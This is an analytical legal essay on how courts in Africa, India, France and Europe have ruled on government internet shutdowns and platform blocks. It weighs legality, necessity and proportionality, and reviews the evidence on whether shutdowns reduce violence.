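After the disputed elections of October 2024, mobile networks in Mozambique blocked internet access and restricted social media for weeks. The Centre for Democracy and Human Rights (CDD), a Mozambican non-profit, and other groups sued three operators and won in early December, according to Techpoint Africa's *Mozambique's top court blocks internet shutdown powers the government wrote into law*. A year later, on 16 December 2025, the Council of Ministers approved Decree 48/2025, a regulation on controlling telecommunications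 traffic. TechAfrica News' *Mozambique Enacts New Regulation to Strengthen Telecom Traffic Control and Security* (2025) lists its official aims, including national security and protection against cyberattacks and AI-driven fraud. CDD said the government had ignored the lessons of 2024 and was trying to create a legal basis for restricting fundamental rights.

The decree allowed the telecoms regulator, INCM, to monitor traffic, demand information from operators, and give them binding technical instructions. INCM could also intervene in their networks with its own technology and without their consent, and one provision allowed "any other measures". Under Article 5, it could suspend services when it had verified "or presumed" fraud or an imminent risk of fraud, as quoted in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Mozambique court nullifies decree allowing government to shut down internet* (2026).

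360 Mozambique's *INCM to Block Telecommunications in Case of Risk* quotes a clause that let the regulator order "partial or total blocking" when there was an imminent risk to public security or the state, but only "by judicial order". The safeguard was weaker for fraud, where the regulator could act on a presumption without asking a judge. India's Suspension Rules do not require a judicial order for blocking on security grounds.

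CDD could not itself take the decree to the Council, so on 29 January 2026 it petitioned the Ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints against the government. The Ombudsman accepted the substance of the petition and on 17 February asked the Council for an abstract review, which examines a rule without a dispute over a particular use of it. CDD's *Conselho Constitucional continua em silêncio sobre o pedido de declaração de inconstitucionalidade* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman argued the decree was unconstitutional both organically, meaning the wrong body made it, and materially, meaning its content conflicts with the constitution.

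The Council ruled on 29 July 2026, in Judgment 6/CC/2026, and struck down 18 provisions for organic unconstitutionality. Its reasoning, as EU SEE's *Constitutional Council Strikes Down Key Telecommunications Surveillance and Shutdown Provisions* and CIPESA report it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The powers restrict freedom of expression and information, privacy, and the confidentiality of communications.
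2. Only the Assembly of the Republic, Mozambique's parliament, may legislate to restrict fundamental rights of this kind.
3. The Council of Ministers may issue regulations, but not ones that create such restrictions themselves.
4. By approving the decree, the government took parliament's place "in defining the essential content of fundamental rights", contrary to Article 178 of the constitution.
5. The provisions are therefore invalid, whether or not the powers would be useful.

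The Council did not need to ask whether fraud was a serious problem or whether a suspension would reduce it. Even a carefully drafted decree with a proportionate shutdown power would have failed for the same reason. The ruling does not appear to reject court-ordered blocking, since EU SEE's account of the invalidated powers includes suspension for suspected fraud but does not mention blocks that a judge has approved.

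Reviewing the decree before anyone had used it had major advantages. The judges worked without a riot going on outside, and no official could say that an adverse ruling would lead to deaths that night. The ruling removed the power seven and a half months after the decree and just over five months after the Ombudsman's request. That was slow compared with Zimbabwe, but the decree took nobody offline in the meantime. Somebody with standing has to request this kind of review, and if the Ombudsman had turned CDD down, the group might have had to wait for a shutdown.

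Techpoint Africa points out that parliament could still enact the same powers. Parliament is already legislating in this area. *Novo regime jurídico da segurança cibernética e dos crimes cibernéticos*, a guide by the law firm PLMJ, covers new acts on cybersecurity and cybercrime, published on 1 July 2026. CIPESA reads the judgment as requiring any law granting these powers to respect constitutional and human rights protections. That is surely correct as law, but a ruling on organic unconstitutionality gives parliament little guidance on what those protections require.

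It is also unclear how much detail parliament would have to put in the statute. India's Telecommunications Act lists the grounds for a suspension and leaves the duration and procedure to government rules. If Mozambique followed that model, parliament would create the power to order shutdowns, but someone could argue that the maximum length of a shutdown is part of the "essential content" of the right and that ministers may not set it.

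### When parliament supplies the missing law

The main weakness of the third position is that a government can often fix the defect. In Zimbabwe, an order signed by a different official might have been enough. In Togo, Tanzania and Mozambique, the government would need new legislation or at least new rules, but a government with a secure majority can usually get them. Officials may even learn from the litigation what to draft. In Mozambique, a court ruled against the mobile operators in 2024, and a year later the government approved a decree. Now that the government has lost the decree, the obvious next step is to introduce a bill.

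A clear legal basis does not necessarily make shutdowns rare. India has had specific rules on them since 2017, yet Verbruggen notes that it accounted for more than half of the 213 shutdowns Access Now counted worldwide in 2019. A legality argument can also fail on appeal, as it did in Pakistan when the Supreme Court found the missing power to order shutdowns in another section of the telecommunications act.

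Still, having to pass a law constrains the government. Ministers must defend the bill in public, the opposition can propose limits, and anyone can challenge the resulting text before the next crisis. The legality test also requires the law to be precise, so a statute allowing "any other measures" would fail even if parliament had passed it unanimously.

Kenya has already had a dispute over blocking powers granted by parliament. In May 2025 the High Court barred the government, the regulator and telecom operators from disrupting internet access. Parliament later amended the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, giving the government a new power to shut down social media platforms. *Government Loses Power to Block Social Media After Court Ruling* (Sama, 2025) reports that Justice Lawrence Mugambi suspended two major sections of the amendment, which removed that power at least for now. In a case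 like this, judges can't settle the dispute by asking whether parliament has acted, so they have to examine what the law allows.

The ECOWAS Court reached similar conclusions in later cases. Guinea's authorities restricted the internet and social media in March and October 2020, around a constitutional referendum and a presidential election. Four organisations sued in July 2021. On 31 October 2023, in *Association des Blogueurs de Guinee v. The State of Guinea* (2023), the court found violations of freedom of expression and the right to information. CIPESA takes the case to show that a legal basis is not enough, and that the government must also prove a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

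That is the right rule, but Guinea's case is a weak demonstration of it. According to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea*, the applicants asked for a default judgment because the government had filed no defence, so nobody argued that a statute authorised the restrictions or that they were necessary. The applicants also gained little. GhaLII's case summary, *ECOWAS Community Court of Justice* (2023), reports that the court held that Guinea must enact safeguards but refused damages because the applicants had not put a figure on their losses.

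The ECOWAS Court went further on harm in Senegal's case, holding on 14 May 2025 that the country had violated the right to work, as well as freedom of expression and access to information, by cutting internet services and social media in June and July 2023. One of the two applicants was an IT consultant (Internet Society, *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression*, 2025). Recognising lost work as a rights violation gives judges another harm to weigh if they reach the balancing stage, particularly when a shutdown stops ordinary business and very little political speech.

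The court ordered Senegal to refrain from "unlawful or arbitrary" internet restrictions in future, a phrase that Toussi (2025) quotes and regards as a binding standard for all ECOWAS countries. If the order had barred only "unlawful" restrictions, Senegal could have continued shutdowns by passing a law that authorized them. Because the order also bars "arbitrary" restrictions, which usually include disproportionate ones, such a law would probably not be enough. But the order does not forbid every shutdown, and a future government could argue that its shutdown was neither unlawful nor arbitrary.

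Courts therefore do best to start with legality but not always stop there. A judge who finds that an official had no power to order a shutdown can and should end it that day. Where shutdowns recur, it would help if the judge also explained, even briefly, whether the order would have been proportionate if a valid law had authorized it. Many judges avoid deciding more than they must, and a hurried opinion on proportionality could be worse than none. But if courts always stop at legality, they will have no precedents on proportionality once the government passes a valid law.

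### The rulings compared

Few shutdowns come before a judge. According to Verbruggen, Access Now knew of 196 shutdowns in 2018 but only five new court cases. Among the cases here, the restriction was still in force at the time of the ruling only in Zimbabwe and Tanzania, so only the judges there could order the authorities or operators to restore access. The times below run from the start of the restriction to the ruling, except for Mozambique.

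| Case | Ground | Remedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, January 2019 | The wrong minister issued the directive | Directives suspended, full service restored | 6 days |
| Indonesia, June 2020 | A power over unlawful content did not cover internet access | Declaration of illegality | Over 9 months |
| Togo, June 2020 | No national law authorised the shutdown | 2 million CFA francs per applicant, a new legal framework, no repetition | 2 years 9 months |
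| Nigeria, July 2022 | No law authorised the suspension of Twitter | Policies to be aligned with free expression, no repetition | 13 months |
| Guinea, October 2023 | Unjustified restriction, which the state did not defend | Duty to enact safeguards, no damages | 3 years from the second restriction |
| Senegal, May 2025 | Violation of expression, information and the right to work | No further unlawful or arbitrary restrictions | Almost 2 years |
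| Mozambique, July 2026 | Only parliament may define limits on fundamental rights | 18 provisions struck down | 7.5 months from the decree |
| Tanzania, November 2026 | A power over specific posts did not cover a whole platform | All restrictions on X to be lifted immediately | 18 months |

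## Whether a total shutdown can be the least restrictive measure

The dispute over blanket shutdowns is largely about whether a narrower measure would have worked, but a judge must first decide whether shutdowns achieve the purpose officials order them for. If they do not, they fail at the suitability stage and the judge need not consider alternatives. Otherwise, the judge must ask whether a narrower measure would have achieved as much, or at least enough, depending on which version of necessity the court applies.

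### Do shutdowns reduce violence?

The effect of shutdowns on violence is hard to measure. Officials tend to order shutdowns when they expect violence, so places with shutdowns will look more violent than places without them, even if the shutdowns help. Comparing the same place before and after a shutdown has the opposite problem. Riots usually end within days, so a shutdown ordered at the peak will seem to have worked even if it did nothing.

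The best-known research is on India. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that shutdowns were much more strongly associated with increases in violent collective action than with non-violent protest. Rydzak infers that people who cannot coordinate a peaceful march turn to violence, which needs less planning. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) describes the Indian pattern as a surge of rioting in the days after a shutdown began. It also examines daily records of protest in African countries that cut services between 2017 and mid-2019. After a shutdown, protests in those countries often escalated or continued as before, although the results varied between countries.

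These findings are only associations. *Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller 2024), a preliminary paper, offers a way to separate the effect of a shutdown from that of the unrest that prompted it. When Indian officials shut down the network in a district, some people near its edge keep their signal because a long-range tower in the next district still reaches them. Officials meant to cut these people off too, for the same reasons, so they make a good comparison group for neighbours who lost service.

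Schiller collected data on more than 500 shutdowns between 2012 and 2022 and could make this comparison for 214 of them, leaving out Jammu and Kashmir. From the week before a shutdown to the week after, the number of riots fell by about 0.46 per subdistrict where the signal stayed on and by only about 0.21 where it was cut. From this difference, he estimates that a shutdown adds about a quarter of a riot per subdistrict. He detected no effect on peaceful protest. The fall in both groups may explain why officials trust shutdowns, since they cut the network at the height of the unrest and credit the shutdown when the unrest subsides.

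This is the strongest design in the Indian research, but the estimate is imprecise. Under Schiller's most cautious calculation of the error, it is significant only at the 10% level. He also counts only subdistricts that recorded some conflict in the fortnight around a shutdown, so a town that a shutdown kept calm would not appear in his data, even though officials say prevention is their aim.

More recent work on Myanmar found that a shutdown did have an effect, though not on violence. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control* studied the nationwide block on mobile data that the military ordered six weeks after its 2021 coup. He estimated mobile coverage in each township and combined the estimates with records of protests and violence and with more than 17 million Facebook posts. If the internet mattered, the block should have had the largest effect in the townships with the most people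 online.

Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25%. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9%. Fertig found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Later shutdowns had no significant effect on protests, probably because arrests and surveillance had already driven political discussion off Facebook.

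The comparison between townships is better evidence than the overall fall in protests, which might have happened anyway. It could still mislead if the army cracked down hardest in well-connected cities during the same weeks, although such a crackdown should have shown up as more attacks on civilians. A court would find the result hard to count as a success, because the shutdown reduced peaceful demonstrations, which a government may not suppress as a threat, and did not measurably reduce the violence.

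*Technology of Liberation or Control*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the same research, links internet access in Myanmar to more political violence and military control over the long run. This gives defenders of shutdowns some support, but a long-run association does not show that cutting access for a week would reduce violence.

In a 2015 study of Syria, Anita Gohdes compared documented daily killings by the government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. According to a summary by EFF, a digital rights organisation, killings spiked just before and during the outages. The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* adds that victims during outages were more likely to be civilians, and that fighting increased significantly the day before an outage. Gohdes argues that the regime used outages to disrupt its opponents' communications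 while it attacked them.

On that reading, the outages and the killings probably had a common cause, a planned offensive, so her data do not show that leaving the network on would have saved the victims. But given those data, a judge cannot safely assume that a government that cuts the network during a war is trying to protect the public. In later work on Syria, described in Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, Gohdes found that the regime's violence was more targeted where it allowed more internet access and more indiscriminate where it restricted it.

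The stated aim may also be doubtful in a democracy. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the pattern of shutdowns in India fits the targeting of political opponents rather than an impartial response to security threats. She did not test whether shutdowns reduce violence. But if politics partly determines where officials cut the network, judges should look harder at the first stage of proportionality, which they usually pass over quickly.

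None of these studies found that shutdowns reduced violence, and the Indian study with the strongest design found that they increased riots. This is a good reason to make governments prove the case for a shutdown, but it does not show that shutdowns never work. The results are averages, so a two-hour cut could have stopped a lynching without the results showing it. Schiller had not yet separated day-long shutdowns from longer ones, or mobile-only shutdowns from those that also cut broadband, and these distinctions matter most for a necessity test.

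### The Indian government's own evidence

Governments could study this better than academics can, because they have the police logs and know exactly when and where they cut the service. Governments in India had not done so by December 2021, when the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021).

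The Department of Telecommunications told the committee that it did not assess whether shutdowns achieved their objectives, because the home ministry or the states ordered them. The home ministry had not assessed their impact either. Neither body kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered or had studied whether internet access was linked to communal riots. When the committee asked for a measure of success, a home ministry official suggested estimating how many inflammatory messages a shutdown had stopped. He conceded that the estimate might be "slightly subjective" but said it drew on experience.

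Even if that measurement were accurate, it would not help much, because a total shutdown stops nearly all online messages by design and the relevant question is whether fewer people get hurt.

The committee also asked how the government could apply the proportionality principle without any study of whether shutdowns work. The department replied that the authority imposing the shutdown could supply the parameters. The committee called the replies on this subject vague. It concluded that there was "no empirical proof" that shutdowns had effectively controlled unrest, and recommended that the government commission a thorough study.

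The committee concluded that evidence on whether shutdowns work was missing, so citing this as a finding that they fail overstates it. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had told the committee, citing Rydzak, that shutdowns do not pacify protests and often encourage violence. The committee replied that checking such claims was beyond the scope of its inquiry. In court, however, the lack of evidence counts against the government, which has to justify the restriction. The committee later complained of a lack of government action and repeated its recommendations, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Standing Committee on IT highlights lack of action taken by the Government*.

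The lack of evidence is not limited to India. Rydzak and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no government had presented evidence that any particular shutdown was necessary. The Internet Society counts 140 shutdowns in Iraq between 2018 and 2025 and also notes the lack of evidence that they work.

### The narrower options

Even if a total shutdown reduces violence in some situation, officials can narrow it in several ways, and can combine them. Much of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Bihar, whose officials described their practice to the Standing Committee.

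| Narrower option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller area | Bihar kept each of its three suspensions in 2018 and 2019 within one district | Organisers may be outside the area |
| Shorter time | Bihar's suspensions began at two or three days and never exceeded five | Unrest may resume when service returns |
| Mobile data only | Ethiopia's government moved from national blackouts to mobile-only cuts | It is a total cut for people without a fixed line |
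| One platform | Bihar told providers to stop messages sent through social networking sites and apps | Users can switch to other apps or use a virtual private network |
| Some functions of a platform | Officials could ask a company to disable certain features in the affected area | The company has to cooperate quickly |
| Essential services left on | Bihar's rules exempt public services on government networks, including banking and railways | Officials must prepare the exemptions in advance |

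Bihar's rules date from September 2017, about six weeks after the central government issued the original Suspension Rules. They allow officials to request a suspension only when there is no other way to stop the messages. The committee praised them and recommended a uniform procedure for the whole country. Bihar shows that Indian officials can write narrower orders, but nobody has shown that those orders controlled violence as well as broader ones would have.

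Central government officials were less sure that they could block services selectively. The committee asked whether it was technically feasible to block only the services that terrorists or rioters were likely to use. The Department of Telecommunications first said it needed more time to study the question. It then said that cloud-hosted services are hard to block selectively because they run from many locations in many countries and keep moving between servers. Websites with fixed addresses are easier to block. A department official said he could tell the committee whether it was possible to block apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram after the department had decided what to do about the telecom regulator's advice on such services.

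The last answer confuses engineering with policy, because an operator's ability to block an app does not depend on whether a regulator wants to license it. The general objection is also weaker since Indian authorities blocked Telegram during the medical entrance exams in June 2026. The better objection is that some users will move to another app within minutes of a selective block. Nobody seems to have measured how many do so in the middle of a riot. A platform block achieves little if most rioters switch at once, but it may achieve nearly everything that a total shutdown would if only a determined few do.

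When the committee asked how the government protected ordinary citizens, the department answered that voice calls and text messages stay on during an internet suspension. This reduces the harm, because people can still call an ambulance. But it also weakens the case for stopping all data, because rumours can spread by text message too. An official who accepts that risk for calls and texts should be able to explain why it justifies blocking online banking.

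The length of a shutdown probably deserves the most attention, since the Kashmir ruling requires officials to adjust an order as the emergency changes. In May 2023 the government of the Indian state of Manipur suspended the internet during ethnic violence and kept renewing the suspension. Two residents challenged seven orders, dated 3 to 26 May, in Supreme Court Observer's *Complete Petition in Chongtham Victor Singh Anr Vs State of Manipur* (2023). They accepted that the government might have faced an emergency at first, but argued that it had kept the internet off for weeks after the emergency eased, repeatedly citing a fear that "anti-social elements" might spread rumours. This is one side's account, but if it is right, officials needed to compare the shutdown with the alternatives again before issuing the later orders, and did not.

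### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, centred its necessity test on time in a ruling of 1 April 2025 on the blocking of TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Severe riots had begun there on 13 May 2024, while parliament was considering a change to who could vote in local elections. Several people died over the next two days, armed groups put up roadblocks, and prisoners mutinied in the capital. On 14 May the Prime Minister decided to block TikTok throughout the territory. The block began the next day, when the government also declared a state of emergency, and ended on 29 May.

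Campaigners asked for an urgent suspension of the block and lost. According to Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, the judge found no evidence that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for them, at a time when all other social networks and the press remained available. The full case took until the following spring. In its decision, the Conseil d'État (2025) reasoned as follows:

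1. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that cannot deal with a crisis under the existing rules may go beyond them, provided that the measure is indispensable and a court can review it fully.
2. The law on states of emergency lets the interior minister interrupt online services that incite or glorify terrorism. That power does not prevent the Prime Minister from blocking a service for another reason, if no measure under emergency or ordinary law would meet the need.
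3. Freedom of expression includes the freedom to use online services. An authority therefore may not normally interrupt one except where a statute allows it.
4. Exceptional circumstances can justify a complete interruption, but only a provisional one. There must be no technical means of taking a milder measure immediately, and the interruption may last no longer than officials need to find such a measure and put it in place.
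5. The Prime Minister was entitled to block TikTok at first. The unrest was exceptionally serious, and content inciting violence was spreading very quickly through the platform's algorithms.
6. However, he had blocked it indefinitely, for as long as the disorder continued, and had not made the block depend on the absence of alternatives, such as disabling some of TikTok's functions. The interference was therefore disproportionate, and the court annulled the decision.

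The fourth step is a sensible compromise between the two positions. An official facing a riot can order a total block in the first hour without proving that every alternative would fail, but must immediately start looking for a workable alternative and lift the block when one is ready, even if people are still rioting. India's 15-day limit, by contrast, lets an order run for its full period even if a narrower measure becomes available sooner.

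The test would be difficult to enforce without records, since officials control how hard they search for alternatives. A judge would want to know when officials first contacted the company, what they asked for and how it responded. The French judges did not examine any such history. They found the order defective because it did not link the block to the search for alternatives, but they did not find that a partial block would have worked. The Prime Minister might therefore have won with a better-drafted order.

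The court also applied the suitability test loosely, accepting that TikTok was likely to aggravate the riots without asking for evidence that blocking it reduced them. Because the case concerned one platform and the rest of the internet kept running, it does not establish that a government could lawfully cut all access on the same terms. A blanket shutdown would be much harder to justify, since blocking one platform would be an obvious milder alternative.

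Supporters of the legality-first approach have a more basic complaint. La Quadrature du Net, which challenged the block in its *Requête introductive d'instance* (2024), argued in the case that human rights treaties require restrictions on expression to have a basis in law. The court replied that its settled case law on exceptional circumstances was a sufficiently foreseeable basis. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) rightly warns that the ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. A legislature could put the court's rule on duration in a statute that names an official and defines the emergency, without including the unwritten power to act beyond the law.

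### Collateral effects in the European Court of Human Rights

In website-blocking cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Court of Human Rights has required states to take account of collateral effects.

*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*, decided in December 2012, arose from a Turkish court's order to block one website alleged to insult the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder. The site was on Google Sites, where anyone could publish pages. Turkey's telecoms authority said the only technical way to block the site was to block the whole service, and the court changed its order accordingly. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to the unrelated Google Sites page where he kept his academic work.

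The European Court found a violation of freedom of expression. The Turkish judges had relied on the telecoms authority's view without asking whether a narrower block was possible, and there was no sign that they had weighed the interests at stake. They should have considered that making so much information inaccessible would have a "significant collateral effect" on internet users. The Court also noted that nobody appeared to have told Google it was hosting illegal content, which would have been an obvious first step.

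In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia*, decided in June 2020, Russian officials had blocked the IP address of a site with stories about cannabis. The block accidentally took down Kharitonov's site, which carried news about electronic publishing, because both sites used the same hosting company and shared that address. The Russian courts treated the block as lawful without assessing its effect on him. The European Court again found a violation. It held that an agency ordering a block must make sure that the block strictly targets the illegal content and has no arbitrary or excessive effects, whatever technical method is used.

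In both cases the court treated the problem largely as one of legality. A law that lets officials block a site without considering which other sites the block will take down does not protect people against arbitrary use of the power, so the restriction is not "prescribed by law". A government that never assessed these collateral effects therefore cannot easily defend the order later by arguing that the threat was grave, as it might if the effects mattered only when weighing proportionality.

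Neither case involved a riot or a war, and a government could reasonably say that preventing killings justifies more collateral harm than removing an insult does. But a total shutdown does far more harm than the loss of a few web pages. People miss medical care and lose wages, and India's mobile operators estimated their own losses at 24.5 million rupees an hour in each service area affected. The rulings require officials to estimate such harm before they act, though they set no limit on it. The Turkish authorities were not excused from this requirement by their argument that the block was the only technical way.

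### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would compare a total shutdown with a narrower measure in similar places. A study that finds a shutdown better than doing nothing cannot establish necessity, because a platform block might have achieved the same result. Governments that order many shutdowns already have cases to study, but they would need to record the exact hours, area and services of each order, along with hourly police reports of violence before, during and after it. The central database that the Standing Committee recommended would cover much of the information about the orders. Researchers would also need records of officials' shutdown requests that a superior refused, since those places probably faced a similar threat with the network on.

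A government could run an experiment without cutting off anyone who would otherwise have stayed online. When it is ready to end a shutdown across several districts, it could choose some of them at random and restore service there a day early, either fully or with one messaging app still blocked. If violence rose no faster there than in the other districts, the last day of the shutdown was unnecessary. This would test when to lift a shutdown, not whether to start one, but most of the harm from long shutdowns comes after the first night.

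Claims about feasibility are easier to check. When there is no emergency, operators could test whether they can block a named app in one district within an hour while keeping hospitals and payment systems connected. If the test succeeded, an official could no longer claim that a total shutdown was the only technical option. If it failed, the official would have a much stronger case for a brief total shutdown, and operators would know what to fix before the next emergency.

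Good data could weaken either side's argument. If short total shutdowns repeatedly prevented deaths that platform blocks did not, it would be hard to argue that a narrower measure is always available. If they made no difference, or caused more rioting as Schiller's estimate suggests, the case for allowing them under safeguards would be much weaker. No experiment can settle how much less effective an alternative may be before officials can reject it. Courts would still have to decide that, and the Indian Supreme Court left the question open in 2020.

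## Whether published orders and periodic review restrain governments

Supporters of safeguards expect an official who must sign, publish and defend a shutdown order to issue fewer or narrower orders. Opponents expect the official to complete the paperwork and cut the network anyway. India is the best place to test these predictions because its Supreme Court required publication and periodic review in January 2020, and officials have ordered hundreds of shutdowns since.

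If safeguards work, they probably do so mostly when a home secretary turns down a police request or when the police decide not to make one. Nobody publishes those decisions, so outsiders can only count the shutdowns that went ahead and look for the documents behind them.

### Orders the public could not read

Access Now's annual reports record 121 shutdowns in India in 2019, 109 in 2020, 106 in 2021, 84 in 2022, 116 in 2023 and 84 in 2024. The total fell by about 30% over five years, though it nearly returned to its 2019 level in 2023. The 2020 ruling and changes in the amount of unrest may both have contributed to the fall, but the yearly totals are not enough to separate their effects.

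Between January 2020 and December 2022, 18 of India's 28 states cut the internet at least once, and 11 of those 18 did not publish their suspension orders, although the Supreme Court had directed them to. These figures come from a 2023 report by the Internet Freedom Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which collated reports of 127 shutdowns and is summarised in *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024).

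That is poor compliance with a ruling of the country's highest court, but the figure has limits. It counts states, not orders, so it does not measure the share of orders that were published. It also excludes the union territories, which include Delhi and Jammu and Kashmir. The number of shutdowns is much lower than Access Now's total of 299 for the same three years, so the two counts must use different methods or sources. Both groups campaign against shutdowns, although anyone can check whether an order is on a government website.

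Even less is known about the Review Committees. The Internet Freedom Foundation and Human Rights Watch found that governments did not publish the committees' orders either. Without these orders, people outside government can hardly tell how often a committee met, what it read, or whether it ever found a shutdown unlawful. This leaves a serious gap in the case for safeguards, because the committee is the only body that must look at every order.

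Someone who wants to see an order can request it under India's right to information law. Officials have up to 30 days to answer, as Maheshwari and Daka point out, and may refuse if disclosure would harm the country's sovereignty or integrity. An order may now last at most 15 days, so two consecutive orders can expire before the answer is due.

In 2024 the Foundation for Media Professionals, a journalists' group, went back to the Supreme Court about the missing review orders. The court reaffirmed its 2020 ruling and clarified that governments must publish Review Committees' orders, though not their deliberations. This is a reasonable compromise because officials can discuss intelligence freely and the public still learns the result. But the central government did not include the clarification in its new Suspension Rules that November.

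West Bengal provides the best evidence that publication matters. In 2022 the state government suspended internet access to prevent cheating in school exams. According to Maheshwari and Daka, it published the order and the Review Committee's findings only after a petitioner named Biradar had challenged the order. After reading them, the High Court judges stayed the shutdown because it failed the proportionality test.

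A published order led to a ruling that stopped a shutdown, as the Supreme Court had hoped in 2020. The case is less encouraging about the Review Committee, which had already examined the order and left it in force. The judges reached the opposite conclusion from little more than the same papers. Publication also depended on a petitioner willing to sue over an order he could not yet read.

### The 4G ruling of May 2020

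The fullest record of how officials behaved after the January 2020 ruling comes from Kashmir itself. It appears in the Supreme Court of India's *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), which Justice Ramana and the two other judges from the earlier case decided on 11 May. The judgment lists 13 orders that the local government issued between 14 January and 27 April. These are the ones that changed something:

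| Date of order, 2020 | Mobile data | Fixed lines |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 2G in five districts of Jammu, approved websites only | Hospitals and other essential institutions in Kashmir |
| 18 January | The same, extended to the rest of Jammu and two districts of Kashmir | Software companies added |
| 24 January | 2G in every district, approved websites only | Approved websites only |
| 31 January to 24 February | The approved list grows from 329 to 1,674 websites | Approved websites only |
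| 4 March | 2G, all websites | All websites |
| 15 April | No change | All websites, with no speed limit |

The orders came about nine days apart on average, close to the seven working days the court had set between reviews. Access also widened considerably in the first seven weeks. This is the best sign in India that time limits and repeated review can loosen a shutdown, although the Solicitor General had told the court before the January ruling that officials were already relaxing the restrictions. After 4 March, the orders stopped easing restrictions on mobile users. The local government issued five more by the end of April, and all five kept mobile users at 2G.

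By then India was in a national lockdown against COVID-19. The Foundation, a school association and a third petitioner asked the court to restore 4G. They argued that doctors could not get medical information quickly enough and that pupils could not attend video classes. As a milder course, they suggested limiting the restrictions to the areas with trouble or trying faster service in some places first. They also alleged that the local government had never set up a Review Committee.

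The Solicitor General replied that people could download health information over 2G and that fixed lines were open. The government was also printing 160,000 pamphlets and broadcasting lessons on 16 television channels. He counted 108 terrorist incidents since August 2019, in which 30 civilians had died.

The judges accepted much of the petitioners' legal argument. In paragraphs 16 to 18, they noted that the orders covered the whole territory without explaining why every district needed the restriction. They wrote that officials should restrict only areas where it was absolutely necessary. The government's own figures supported this criticism, since 99 of the 108 incidents had happened in Kashmir province and nine in Jammu.

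The court nevertheless left every order in force. Ramana wrote in paragraph 19 that the petitioners' points would merit consideration in normal circumstances, but that the judges could not ignore cross-border terrorism. In paragraph 23 he wrote that a Review Committee of state officials might not be able to deal with issues affecting the whole nation. The court therefore created a Special Committee, chaired by the central government's Home Secretary, with the central government's communications secretary and the chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir as members. The committee was to "immediately determine" whether the restrictions had to continue and to consider the petitioners' alternatives.

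This was a worse outcome than in January. The judges had the orders this time, had identified what was wrong with them, and could at least have required separate reasons for Jammu within a week. Instead they asked more senior officials in the executive to review the restrictions. The chief secretary headed the administration that had imposed them, and the Home Secretary's ministry oversaw that administration. The court set the committee no deadline and did not ask it to publish anything or report back. The judges also disposed of the petitions, which gave up their chance to check what the committee did.

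Ramana's concern about expertise was fair. Judges in Delhi could not easily tell whether faster mobile data would help militants in a particular valley, and there had been eleven attacks and clashes in the ten days to 5 May. But a committee of the security officials' colleagues and superiors was unlikely to restrain them much.

In August 2020 the government restored 4G on a trial basis in two districts, Ganderbal and Udhampur, much as the petitioners had suggested. It restored 4G everywhere else on 5 February 2021, almost nine months after the ruling and 18 months after the blackout began.

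### Delhi in July 2026

The 2024 Rules had their most public test in the capital. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a protest movement, had occupied Jantar Mantar since 20 June to demand the resignation of the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, over a leaked medical entrance exam. The home ministry issued the first of its six suspension orders for the site on 17 July.

In its petition against those orders, the Software Freedom Law Centre asked the court to require publication of all future orders. According to Jha, the Centre had observed several cases in which people reported a shutdown before they could find the order behind it. Because the Rules set no deadline for publication, people may not know the legal basis of a restriction while it is in force, when they most need to.

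The Centre also objected that officials had issued the orders mechanically. The Pioneer quotes its argument that the repetition itself was a reason to examine whether officials had made each decision independently. Six orders in a week could mean that officials reconsidered the situation each time, as short orders are meant to make them do, or that they only changed the dates. A court could have tested this by comparing the texts of the six orders to see what had changed.

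Pradhan's resignation on 25 July ended the protest and with it the shutdown. Neither the Review Committee nor a judge appears to have played any part in ending it. The Centre withdrew its petition once service was back, so no court ruled against the shutdown order, and the home ministry remained free to use the same kind of order again.

### Delhi in October 2026

It did so eleven weeks later. The CJP called a protest for Saturday 10 October against Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, over alleged irregularities in a revision of the electoral rolls. The police refused permission, citing short notice.

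The authorities planned to close 57 metro stations. On 9 October the Supreme Court told them to reconsider, to regulate the trains without stopping them completely, and to announce their decisions widely so that passengers could plan, as Roy reports in *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests*. At 10 that night, mobile internet went off within 4 kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of the central government, and stayed off for 24 hours.

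*Delhi protests* (Roy, 2026) reports that 45 metro stations, mostly in and around central Delhi, were shut on the day of the protest. *No illegal detentions in Delhi during peaceful gatherings, no curbs on movement* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that about 41,000 security personnel were deployed and 7,000 people were detained. A lawyer, Shailendra Mani Tripathi, filed a contempt petition the same day.

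Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana held a special hearing on Sunday 11 October. They found a prima facie case of contempt, meaning the allegations were strong enough to require an answer. They issued notices to the central government's Home Secretary, Govind Mohan, to Delhi's police commissioner and to the head of the metro company.

The judges also directed that trains run normally unless public order required otherwise, that police detain people only as the law allows, and that internet service remain undisturbed. They clarified that they were not taking away the government's powers under the Information Technology Act, according to IANS's *SC directs normal Metro, rail services, uninterrupted internet in Delhi* (2026).

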